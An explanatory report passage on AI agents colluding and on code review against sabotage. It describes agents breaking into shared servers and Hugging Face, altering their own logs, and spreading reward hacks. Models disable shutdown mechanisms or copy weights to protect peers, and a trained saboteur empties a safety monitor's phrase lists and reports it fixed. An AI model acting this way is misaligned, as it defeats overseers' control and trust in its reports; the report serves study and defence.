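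Still, most agents shared what they found even when doing so didn't clearly help them, and the investigators noticed no agents that tried to benefit from the group's work without contributing.

### The causes OpenAI identifies

The clearest cause is that many of the tasks may have been impossible. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The spring incidents began similarly, when agents had no legitimate way to complete a spreadsheet or obtain a database file. OpenAI hadn't meant to set impossible tasks, and the agents rarely gave up on them.

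Long runs made the problem worse. OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and many ran for days. Agents that used more reasoning effort were more likely to join the board, possibly in part because they had more time to come across it and to run out of legitimate ideas.

OpenAI also found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it, and received a high reward. In one of the training runs behind the research model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for weaknesses. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data, rose sharply.

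OpenAI thinks this communication grew out of legitimate training. It trains models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and they seem to have learned to look for collaborators even without it. The research model was also in training while the first message board existed. Wiping the server in July removed the old messages but couldn't undo anything the model had already learned from using them.

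The evidence about training is weaker than the evidence about impossible tasks. OpenAI reviewed old runs and found that the behaviour had increased, but it doesn't report training a comparable model without those rewards. It is therefore unclear how much of the July behaviour came from training and how much any persistent, capable model would have done in the same situation.

### Isolating shared services

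The July repair blocked particular routes but left the agents sharing a server, and they found a new route within two days. After the intrusion, OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment. It is now isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that high-risk agents can reach, and adding separate network controls so that a failure in one layer doesn't let the agents out.

Restricting what agents may write is not enough to prevent coordination. The agents on the July board needed only permission to install packages, because the server kept traces of their requests that others could see. Giving each agent its own copy of the server would remove the shared space, but it would cost more to run, and agents with internet access could still communicate elsewhere. During the intrusion, some also passed files through an outside service and through Hugging Face itself.

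Shared storage can also connect agents that never run at the same time. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in readable parts of the server, and used them to regain administrator control. A company therefore needs to clear shared storage as well as stop the agents that misused it.

### Monitoring, training and production safeguards

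OpenAI already had monitors that read the reasoning of many of its agents, but it hadn't run them on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, as saying that reading agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring".

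OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After a severe alert, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would probably have stopped the June evaluation if someone had classed the alert as severe. The company is also training models to report broken tasks or stop safely, and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. The changes led OpenAI to pause some of its work on new models and delay the release of Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

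OpenAI also argues that its products are much safer than the agents in these tests, because the products run with safeguards that the evaluations left out. In experiments after the incident, models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than 100-fold when they ran with a production harness and system prompt. The technical report calls these experiments preliminary and says the tendency "can" fall by this much, so the figure may not be typical. The experiments measured break-ins, so they don't show whether agents would stop leaving each other messages.

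Even a 100-fold reduction might not be enough for a company that runs that many agents. Suppose that 1,000 of 20,000 agents would normally try to break out. After the reduction, about ten still would, and that could be enough, since the main board in July began with a request from one agent.

### Coordination in plain view

The July case was collusion because the agents worked together in a way that clearly went against OpenAI's interests. They often knew that they were going beyond their task. They made fewer excuses than Mythos 5, which often described its target in the UK AISI incident as simulated. One OpenAI agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

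The agents did not hide their coordination from people. Their messages were terse and full of jargon, but they were in readable English on OpenAI's own server. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed to lack essential context, perhaps because the agents were copies of the same model working on similar tasks. People might therefore find such messages harder to follow than the agents do, even when nobody has tried to disguise them.

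The investigators also found little effort to deceive people. When agents planned to hide their cheating, they planned to hide it from the automated scorer. The clearest exceptions involved Hugging Face, where some agents gave malicious changes harmless-sounding descriptions. Neither report describes any aim beyond passing the test and gaining resources that might help with it.

In about 1,300 records, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did. Some thought it wasn't their job, some saw no way to do it, and some posted their concerns on the message board instead. A few agents refused to take part in the attack, and one called it "clearly unethical", but they didn't tell a person, and their refusal didn't stop the others.

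Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal post by one of the investigators, calls the case a major warning shot and possibly the last one. Investigators could reconstruct what these agents did because the agents were open about it. Agents that expected people to read the board would have more reason to hide their plans, so a later incident could be much harder to detect.

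### Limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They took no payment but accepted free use of its models. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and had the right to remove non-public information. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where their report notes it. They stand by their findings but acknowledge that the report's possible effect on other companies' willingness to invite outside investigators influenced some decisions about drafting and redactions.

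The findings depended heavily on how many records the investigators could see. Their first set of about 285 records covered only around 30% of the relevant activity. They discovered that agents had succeeded in altering some records only after OpenAI gave them a much larger set on the third visit. The final set covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board during the week of the intrusion.

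Many of the records were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although it was one of the two models involved. Sol made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively. The investigators saw no sign that Sol was lying to them, but they couldn't rule it out. This uncertainty matters most for the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people, because that finding relies on Sol's searches.

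They also couldn't question the research model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. Their remit excluded the spring training runs, the June alert and the remedies, so the public account of those comes only from OpenAI. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI hasn't published the exact prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues say that the instructions clearly restricted agents to the intended flaw in each program, but without the full wording, outsiders can't judge whether the prompt also encouraged the agents to keep going regardless of the consequences.

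## Why separate agents act together

OpenAI's agents could communicate through the shared package server, but that doesn't explain why they cooperated. Each agent had its own task and score, and could have ignored the messages. The four main explanations each predict something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Shared reward | Agents cooperate when each gains from the group's success, and stop when their interests conflict |
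| Imitation | An agent that rarely breaks a rule alone will break it after seeing another agent get away with it |
| Similarity | Copies of one model make the same choice without any contact, and unrelated models do so less often |
| Protectiveness | Agents shield other models from harm even when they gain nothing by it |

The OpenAI case can't separate these explanations, because most of the agents were copies of one model that OpenAI had trained to collaborate, they could see what others were getting away with, and some helped their peers to their own detriment. Experiments can vary these conditions one at a time.

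### The same choice without a message

Agents coordinate when one agent's choice depends on what another does or communicates. In parallel behaviour, agents make the same choice independently. For example, two copies of a model might repair the billing program in isolated workspaces and both leave out the check on refunds because they read the request the same way. Anyone who compared the two programs might suspect that the copies had agreed to omit the check.

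Copies of a model share such tendencies, which is why some of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents that Dineen and colleagues tested could read a code without practice.

Researchers can distinguish coordination from parallel behaviour by comparing how often agents act together with and without a shared channel. If two agents each take a forbidden shortcut in 80% of runs when working alone, and their choices are independent, both will take it in 64% of runs without any contact. A shared message board that raises this to 66% explains very little, but a rise to 95% would mean the agents are influencing each other.

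If agents act differently once a communication channel is removed, that doesn't prove they were conspiring, because the channel also carries ordinary information that could change what they do. Copies of the same model also keep everything they learned in training, so they may still act the same way without the channel. If they do, monitoring messages won't help, since there are none to read. Using unrelated models might help, and it might also help when a reviewer shares the author's blind spots.

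### Shared rewards

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to work in groups of up to nine copies, with one acting as chief executive and the rest as specialists. Training credited every copy with the group's total result. As training went on, the copies offered one another more help, and the share of runs in which they reviewed each other's work rose from 40% to 67%.

They also became less open with people outside the group. In safety tests, none of the copies took control from humans or joined a cyberattack, and at least 99% of those asked to sign a doctored safety report refused. But in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios, they became less likely to report what was happening to a human. In the safety report scenario, reporting fell partway through training and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect reporting declined because training never rewarded outside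 reporting, though their experiments don't isolate the cause.

A group with a common goal can also contain smaller groups that favour themselves. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for such groups in cooperative jobs such as dividing up software tasks, scheduling meetings and moving supplies between hospitals. They gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without suggesting that the agents use it against the others, and compared the results with runs that had only a public channel.

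They measured collusion in the agents' actions using regret, which is how much more an agent could have earned by changing only its own choice. The pair's advantage is the other agents' average regret minus the pair's. If the others' average regret is 4 points and the pair's is 1, the advantage is 3. An AI judge also rated the agents' conversations for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

The private channel raised the pair's advantage in 11 of 19 models, which is close to what chance would produce. The average increase was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19. The judge's ratings rose more clearly, by 0.51 points. So the agents' conversations looked more collusive, but the pairs didn't reliably gain from the channel. In a longer follow-up, GPT-4.1-mini did gain, but Nakamura and colleagues had picked that model because of its high score in the first round.

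When the pair were instructed to maximise their own combined reward, their advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models. That fits the shared-reward explanation, although the increase from 11 models to 15 is small. The private channel also gave the pair more opportunity to talk, so the experiment can't show whether secrecy itself mattered.

The agents in *Colosseum* had no choice about receiving the channel. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) let agents decline, and tested them in two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and may lie about them, and the next player can challenge the claim. In Cleanup, players compete for apples that stop growing if nobody cleans the river. The researchers offered an agent either a secret channel to one other player or secret strategic hints for both of them, and told the agent that the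 tool was unfair to everyone else. The tool worked only if the chosen partner also agreed.

Ten of twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B always declined, but their refusals depended on the wording. The table shows how often some of the models accepted the secret channel.

| Model | Offer calls the tool unfair | Neutral wording | Offer raises ethical concerns |
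|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 3% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 81% |

The neutral offer still described a private channel that only two players would have, but it didn't call this unfair. Someone trying to set up collusion would have no reason to call it unfair either, so the refusals in the first column offer little protection.

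Zeng and Rudzicz also removed the instruction to maximise survival and points. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, and DeepSeek-R1's fell to 24%. But GPT-4.1 still accepted the channel every time, and none of the eight open-weight models tested this way changed its answers. Pressure to win therefore explains some of the acceptances but leaves many unexplained.

The tools made a large difference in the games, which used only four small open-weight models. In Liar's Bar, partners with a secret channel challenged other players' claims 31% of the time, down from 98%, and their score tripled. About 74% of their secret messages included a promise not to challenge each other. The hints included advice to make such a pact, but the partners with the channel came up with it themselves.

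Liar's Bar rewards lying, and the game's designer offered the channel, so a model could reasonably treat it as part of the game. When the offer no longer mentioned the designer, GPT-4.1 accepted the channel only 52% of the time, but most of the other models that had accepted it did so about as often as before.

### Copying what others got away with

Agents that work together may all cheat without influencing one another, since they might be copies of the same model or have the same impossible task. Criminologists have a similar problem explaining why delinquent teenagers have delinquent friends, because teenagers may learn from their friends or choose friends like themselves. An experimenter can rule out these other explanations by deciding which agents see a teammate cheat. If two groups have the same model, problem and instructions, and differ only in what they see their teammates do, a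 large difference in cheating must come from what they saw.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that used this approach, with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Vaid preregistered the design and predictions of each experiment. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In the team experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it.

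| What a GPT-5.6 Luna agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| A cheat, accepted but later reversed by an audit | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

These figures come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little. The large differences are informative because, in the key comparisons, Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only the label. Agents copied the cheat far more often when the record showed that it had passed the check.

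Approval isn't the whole explanation, though. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still cheated. A teammate's cheat shows an agent how to pass a test that honest code always fails, which is useful whether or not anyone approves. Catching a cheat may therefore not stop other agents from cheating if they can still read the code.

Agents could also start cheating without an example to follow. In teams whose record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. This was parallel behaviour, since none of them had yet seen the others' work. Vaid traced the cheating to a sentence in the instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when they read that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and instructions without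 the sentence.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the record for one problem also cheated more on the next, even though the next problem's record was empty. Within the same conversation, 70% cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, so little of the effect passed through the notes.

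Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw six neighbours' latest code, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

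That comparison is weaker evidence of influence than the experiments with planted records. Vaid chose the first cheater, but later cheaters emerged on their own, and whatever led one agent to cheat may have led its neighbours to cheat too. By the first round after the planted cheat, at most six of a network's 191 unplanted agents (about 3%) could have seen it, yet 11% cheated. Some of these cheaters were probably reacting to honest neighbours' failures. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, and none did when the record was empty. Cheating also depended on the problem, since none of the 3,055 agents that worked on a second problem cheated.

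Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) found a much smaller effect in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* They randomly assigned each of 420 teams a scripted teammate that admitted cheating, reported its broken test honestly or stayed silent. Agents cheated 62.9% of the time with the silent teammate, 66.2% with the cheating one and 55.7% with the honest one, so the honest example changed behaviour more than the dishonest one.

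The two studies differ in ways that may explain the gap. In the second, every agent had a different problem, so there was no working code to copy. The instructions also said that the agent had already failed three times and faced criticism for it, and most agents cheated under that pressure whatever their teammate did. The teammate's behavior affected only models that sometimes cheated and sometimes refused.

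Some models seem to resist copying other agents' cheats, but it isn't clear how general this is. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where Vaid showed it an accepted cheat. By Vaid's account, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Hu and colleagues also found that agents built on small open-weight models could lead stronger commercial ones to cheat, so one well-behaved model may not be enough to keep a team from cheating.

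### Protecting other models

Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz reported in spring 2026 that models would break rules to stop people from shutting down another model. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes the experiments. A model had to grade another model's work or manage the server that held the other model's weights, and doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. Nobody told the first model to prevent the shutdown.

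All seven models tested protected another model at least some of the time, by inflating its grades, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying its weights elsewhere. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a good working history with the other model. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly, refusing the task and arguing that the other model deserved an appeal.

Critics attribute the results to the set-up or to training on human writing. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports the objection that models may have recognised a simulation and behaved accordingly. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai told Axios that people are protective by default, so he would expect models trained on human text to act the same way. Yujin Potter, one of the researchers, replied that the team used "peer-preservation" to name the outcome and never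 claimed that models had a genuine motive to protect each other.

Prompting is another possible cause. According to Kahn, Google DeepMind found that models almost stopped scheming to preserve themselves when their prompts no longer stressed the importance of their goal. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley work, said her team's prompts contained no such language. But the models read about their history with the other model in a file, a prompt or a stored memory, and that history could have led them to act out the role of a loyal colleague. Her team lists role-playing among the possible explanations.

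*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the original study's models, confirmed that they protected a peer more when they had worked well with it. The rates were less stable, and those for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original study's by more than 20 percentage points. The original team also got different results when it reran that model.

The replication replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. Across four models, the level of protection did not differ significantly between the human and the AI. This is evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems. It fits better with a general reluctance to harm a colleague, or with imitation of how people treat colleagues. Confusion is a less likely explanation, at least for Kimi K2.5, because in 99% of the transcripts where it misbehaved, its reasoning included an acknowledgement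 that it was going against its instructions and a justification for doing so.

A model that inflates another model's grades would also be an unreliable reviewer. But rejecting a faulty change to a billing program doesn't normally cause the model that wrote it to be shut down, so these rates can't be carried over to ordinary code review.

### Agents that refuse, warn or check

Separate goals make cooperation harder but don't prevent it. The players in Liar's Bar were rivals, which gave pairs of them a reason to team up against the rest. Their alliances often failed because the chosen partner refused. When GPT-4.1 accepted a secret hint, it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time. Claude always declined, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to a working alliance.

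Honest agents can also limit what a coalition achieves by checking other agents' claims. In some *Colosseum* tests, dishonest agents each spread a false claim about a different colleague's availability. When every agent could reach the others directly or through one intermediary, honest agents checked the claims with one another and often rejected them. They were worse at rejecting false claims when several dishonest agents repeated the same one about a single colleague, because belief in it grew roughly in line with the number of agents repeating it.

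Agents can also correct one another. When an honest agent in one of Vaid's experiments posted a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule, cheats fell from 54 in 84 to 18 in 84. In the large networks, warnings kept cheating at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when honest agents stayed silent. After a warning about a cheat with no label, 20% of agents cheated, but 82% did when the same warning came after the system had accepted the cheat.

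## What code review catches and misses

The honest agents in Vaid's experiments could warn their teammates about a cheat because they had recognised it. A planted flaw in ordinary code is harder to recognise. Before a change to a billing program reaches customers, it may go through automated tests, scanning tools, a human reader and an AI reviewer, and the company may keep a record of who built the finished program and from which source code. These safeguards use different evidence, so one may catch a flaw that another misses.

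### Tests and scanning tools

An automated test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. It covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. A test that uses an invoice dated the 31st won't detect a missing check on refunds, and tests can't reveal a backdoor if they never include its trigger.

Programs can also pass their checks and still have defects. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) reused programs from an earlier study of AI reviewers and found that the published checking code for one set of programs defined its tests but never ran them. Farrag then ran the programs against the strongest public tests for each task, and later found defects in 79 programs that had passed those tests.

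Many scanning tools read code without running it and look for known dangerous patterns. The disabled certificate check in Roesner and Kohno's experiments is one of these patterns. A missing check on refunds is harder for a scanner to find because whether a refund needs approval depends on the company's own rules.

Fuzzing runs a program on large numbers of machine-generated inputs, many more than ordinary tests try. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) reports that a free fuzzing service from Google had helped fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in open-source projects by August 2023. But fuzzers mainly look for crashes and memory errors, and a backdoor that works as its author intended may cause neither.

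Kokkonis and colleagues built a tool called Lily that extends fuzzing to detect unusual behaviour. Lily records the operating system requests that each input triggers, such as opening a file or starting another program. It raises an alarm only if the new version does something that the old version didn't do with the same input and that is also unusual for the new version. Suppose an update makes the billing program email receipts. Emailing is new, but it happens with many ordinary inputs, so Lily doesn't flag it. Lily would flag the update if it made the program open a command line for one particular customer name.

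| What Lily examined | Backdoors detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Single changes (13 with backdoors, 432 safe) | 90% | 0.2% |
| Whole releases (50 with backdoors, 50 safe) | 83% | 4.3% |

Lily left a person fewer than a dozen lines to read, even when a release differed from the previous one by millions of lines. Kokkonis and colleagues conclude that it would probably have stopped three real attacks on open-source projects. However, it was tested on only thirteen backdoored changes, and it doesn't find backdoors that were in the code before a project started using Lily. It also isn't designed to detect a missing check, or code that is worse than its author could have written.

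### Human readers and the XZ Utils backdoor

A human reviewer can ask why a change is necessary and whether its author had a good reason to edit, say, the refund code. Answering these questions takes time and familiarity with the program, which are scarce when agents produce changes faster than people can read them. But human review could already fail before agents wrote much software, as an attack on XZ Utils showed in 2024.

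XZ Utils is a compression tool that most versions of Linux include. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan worked to gain trust within the project, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed the original maintainer to share control. (Mythos 5 used fake identities in a similar way in July 2026.) Jia Tan became a maintainer and, in February 2024, added a backdoor that could have given its owner access to computers through SSH, the standard way to log in remotely.

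Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor the next month. He started looking because SSH logins were using a lot of processing power and a memory-checking tool was reporting errors, as he describes in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). With the compromised version installed, a failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund, who isn't a security researcher, first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy (Debian is a version of Linux), then traced the problem to XZ Utils itself.

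Most of the malicious code was in the repository, in files that looked like test data, although no test in that release used them. The part that activated it was only in the release archives that Linux distributors download. Someone who read every line of source in the repository would therefore have missed it. Other people could also have seen the memory errors, but Jia Tan responded with supposed fixes and discussed the errors openly on mailing lists.

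A user discovered this backdoor while investigating a half-second delay, before most Linux users had received the compromised versions. Nobody had found it by reading a proposed change. Kokkonis and colleagues write that only luck and manual review stopped the known attempts to put backdoors into widely used projects.

### Records of who built what

Build records can expose a mismatch between a repository and a release. Each record links a finished program to the exact source, tools and account that produced it, ideally with a digital signature. Others can then rebuild the program and compare the results, much as in diverse double-compiling. In the XZ case, comparing the release archive with the repository would have revealed the extra code. But a record can't show that the source is safe. Jia Tan was an authorised maintainer, so a signature on the release would have been genuine.

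A useful record of agent-written code would also name the model, harness and instructions behind each change. If a developer discovered a backdoor in one of its models, customers could then look up which files that model had written. Without such records, they might have to rewrite everything, as companies do in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario of a poisoned coding agent.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs, strict access controls and programmes against insider threats. The logs need protection from the agents as well as from people, since some of the OpenAI agents in the July intrusion altered records of their own actions.

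### AI reviewers

AI reviewers can read every change, and they now find nearly all ordinary bugs in small, clearly specified programs. Farrag gave six recent models short Python and Java programs, each with a written requirement, and asked whether the program met it.

| What the reviewer had to provide | Buggy programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict only | 1.0% | 3.7% |
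| A verdict, an explanation and a fix | 0.8% | 5.9% |

If 10 of 100 programs were buggy, asking the models for explanations and fixes would raise the number of correct programs they reject from about three to about five. But when the models correctly rejected a program, 93.1% of their fixes passed its tests, and other models judged that 99.5% of their explanations identified the real defect. When they rejected a correct program, some of their proposed fixes broke it.

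False-alarm rates can vary much more between models than detection rates do. Farrag cites a study in which twelve models reviewed hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but the share of correct designs they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. A company that compared these models only by detection rate would see little difference between most of them, and might choose one that rejects half of its correct designs.

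Reviewers do worse when someone has planted the flaw. *PRWeaver* (2026) reports that AI review tools, running somewhat older models, detected 50% to 79% of planted attacks. Farrag's reviewers also had an easier job, since they read a few lines of code with a statement of exactly what it should do. In a large project, the reviewer often has to work out what the code should do from the rest of the code or from the author's own note.

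### Backdoors in compiled programs

Many users download only the finished executable, which no longer contains the source code's original structure or most of its names. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find backdoors in executables. The researchers added backdoors to several open-source network programs, compiled the programs, and gave the agents standard analysis tools. In most tasks, the agent had to say whether there was a backdoor and where it was. The researchers had not tried hard to disguise the backdoors and thought a skilled person could find them fairly easily.

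The best models found about half of the backdoors hidden in machine code, according to *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the results page for Quesma's benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% and raised false alarms on 17% of clean programs. GPT-5.2-Codex found 46% at its highest reasoning setting and raised no false alarms. Without that setting, it found only 9%, so the result depends heavily on how much computing a company pays for. The benchmark has only 33 tasks, so a model that raised no false alarms could still raise them on several percent of clean programs in wider use. Across all models, 28% of checks on clean programs produced a false alarm.

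Claude Opus 4.6 also found 49% of the backdoors, but in one case it located a backdoor and then dismissed it. The researchers had added seven lines of code that let a message from the network run commands on the machine. The model identified the right function and that it ran commands, but treated this as a normal feature of the program without checking where the commands came from.

These results date from early 2026 and probably understate what the newest models can do. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that on one benchmark of known vulnerabilities, models went from finding under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Finding a backdoor takes many of the same skills as finding an accidental vulnerability, though the two tasks differ.

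### When sabotage is rare

Suppose agents at a company submit 10,000 changes, 10 of which contain sabotage. A reviewer that catches 80% of the sabotaged changes and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag 8 sabotaged changes and about 200 others. Only about one flag in 26 is correct, and two sabotaged changes get through.

If an engineer takes half an hour to investigate each alarm, the company spends about 104 hours finding eight cases. An engineer who has just dismissed 25 false alarms may also be quick to dismiss the next one.

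When sabotage is this rare, lowering the false-alarm rate helps with that workload far more than raising the detection rate. Perfect detection would add two correct alarms, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.2% would remove about 180 false ones. The table applies the rates from the studies above to the same 10,000 changes. The comparison is rough because the studies measured different tasks and Farrag's reviewers were looking for ordinary bugs.

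| Source of the rates | Detection | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 80% | 2% | 8 | 200 |
| Lily, single changes | 90% | 0.2% | 9 | 20 |
| Farrag's reviewers, verdict only | 99% | 3.7% | 10 | 370 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, compiled programs | 49% | 17% | 5 | 1,700 |

Grabowski and colleagues would expect a practical malware detector to have a false-alarm rate below 0.001%, since most software is safe. At 0.001%, the company in the example would get about one false alarm per 100,000 changes.

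### Adding a second reviewer

The company could add a second reviewer with the same error rates. If the two reviewers' errors are independent, knowing that one of them got a change wrong doesn't help predict whether the other will.

The company might investigate a change if either reviewer objects. Each misses 20% of the sabotage, so together they miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, and catch 9.6 of the 10 cases on average. But false alarms nearly double, to 396. Alternatively, it might investigate only if both object, which reduces false alarms to about four (0.02 × 0.02 of the safe changes) but catches only 6.4 of the 10 cases.

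| How the reviewers' errors are related | Either objects: caught | Either objects: false alarms | Both object: caught | Both object: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9.6 | 396 | 6.4 | 4 |
| Half shared | 9 | 300 | 7 | 100 |
| Identical | 8 | 200 | 8 | 200 |

In the middle row, whenever one reviewer makes a mistake, there is a 50% chance that the other makes the same one. This does the most damage when the company requires both to object, because the second reviewer confirms half of the first one's false alarms, raising the total number of false alarms from 4 to 100. If the reviewers always make the same mistakes, the second adds cost without improving the results.

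### When the same model writes and reviews

Language models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, so a company that picks the best models from two different developers may get less independence than it expects.

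Using a different kind of judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge, at scoring work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when they reasoned at high effort, and combining the two kinds of judge helped little. The judges may share errors because their training was similar, or because the criteria left out conventions that human raters took for granted. In the second case, clearer criteria might help more than another judge. Neither study tested reviewers on flaws planted in code.

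A model may also be too generous to its own work. Farrag cites 2023 research on "self-enhancement" bias, in which a model acting as judge favours answers it wrote, and a 2025 study in which AI judges underestimated the correctness of human-written code. This bias differs from sharing the author's blind spots, because a biased reviewer may be able to see a flaw but still give the code the benefit of the doubt.

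Both problems are likely to be worst when the same model writes and reviews the code. If the model lacks the information that refunds need approval, it will probably leave out the check when writing the code and overlook the omission when reviewing it. If poisoned training gave the model a harmful behaviour, the reviewing copy may have it too. Extra copies don't necessarily help, since all three of SICA's AI reviewers let the harmful certificate instruction through.

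A related reviewer can still be the better choice if it is stronger. In Anthropic's 2024 game, a stronger reviewer cut the attacker's win rate from 10% to 1%, so a company that switches to a weaker, unrelated model could easily lose more in skill than it gains in independence. A related model may also be better at reading hidden messages. A sensible combination would be a strong model from another developer and a tool like Lily, which monitors what the program does and is less likely to make the same mistakes as a language model.

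### Auditing the model that wrote the code

A company can also examine the model itself. A reviewer looking at one change may not be able to tell sabotage from a mistake, but an auditor can look for a pattern across thousands of pieces of the model's work. Anthropic took this approach in a January 2026 audit of three models trained to sabotage and two benign ones, and the auditor did not know which were which.

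Treutlein and colleagues built all five from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal code. They trained the saboteurs on examples of sabotage in the company's work. They also trained one saboteur on invented documents that gave Claude a motive for turning against Anthropic. The trained models sometimes deleted data, broke code or gave unhelpful answers, mainly when working on Anthropic's projects.

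An automated auditing agent then generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 different starting instructions. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits of new models, had two hours to identify the saboteurs from these transcripts. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two benign models.

In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. The saboteur emptied the lists of suspicious phrases that the monitor searched for, then reported that the monitor was fixed. The monitor no longer crashed, so a test that checked only for crashes would have passed, but the monitor could no longer detect deception.

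The auditing agent on its own would have found only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but its overall report didn't identify the other two as saboteurs, and their average scores were close to those of the benign models. The benign models also behaved oddly at times, so a few clear cases of sabotage got lost among thousands of transcripts. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. The agent would have succeeded alone if the benign models had behaved as well as the released version of Sonnet 4.5.

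Overt saboteurs were an easier case because they sometimes did damage that no honest mistake could explain, and sometimes stated their aim in their private reasoning. A model that worked only slightly below its ability would leave no single incriminating transcript, so auditors would have to compare its average performance across many tasks. Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their auditing agents do this effectively, and they also warn that recognizing an evaluation could help a saboteur pass an audit.

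### Flaws found and flaws fixed

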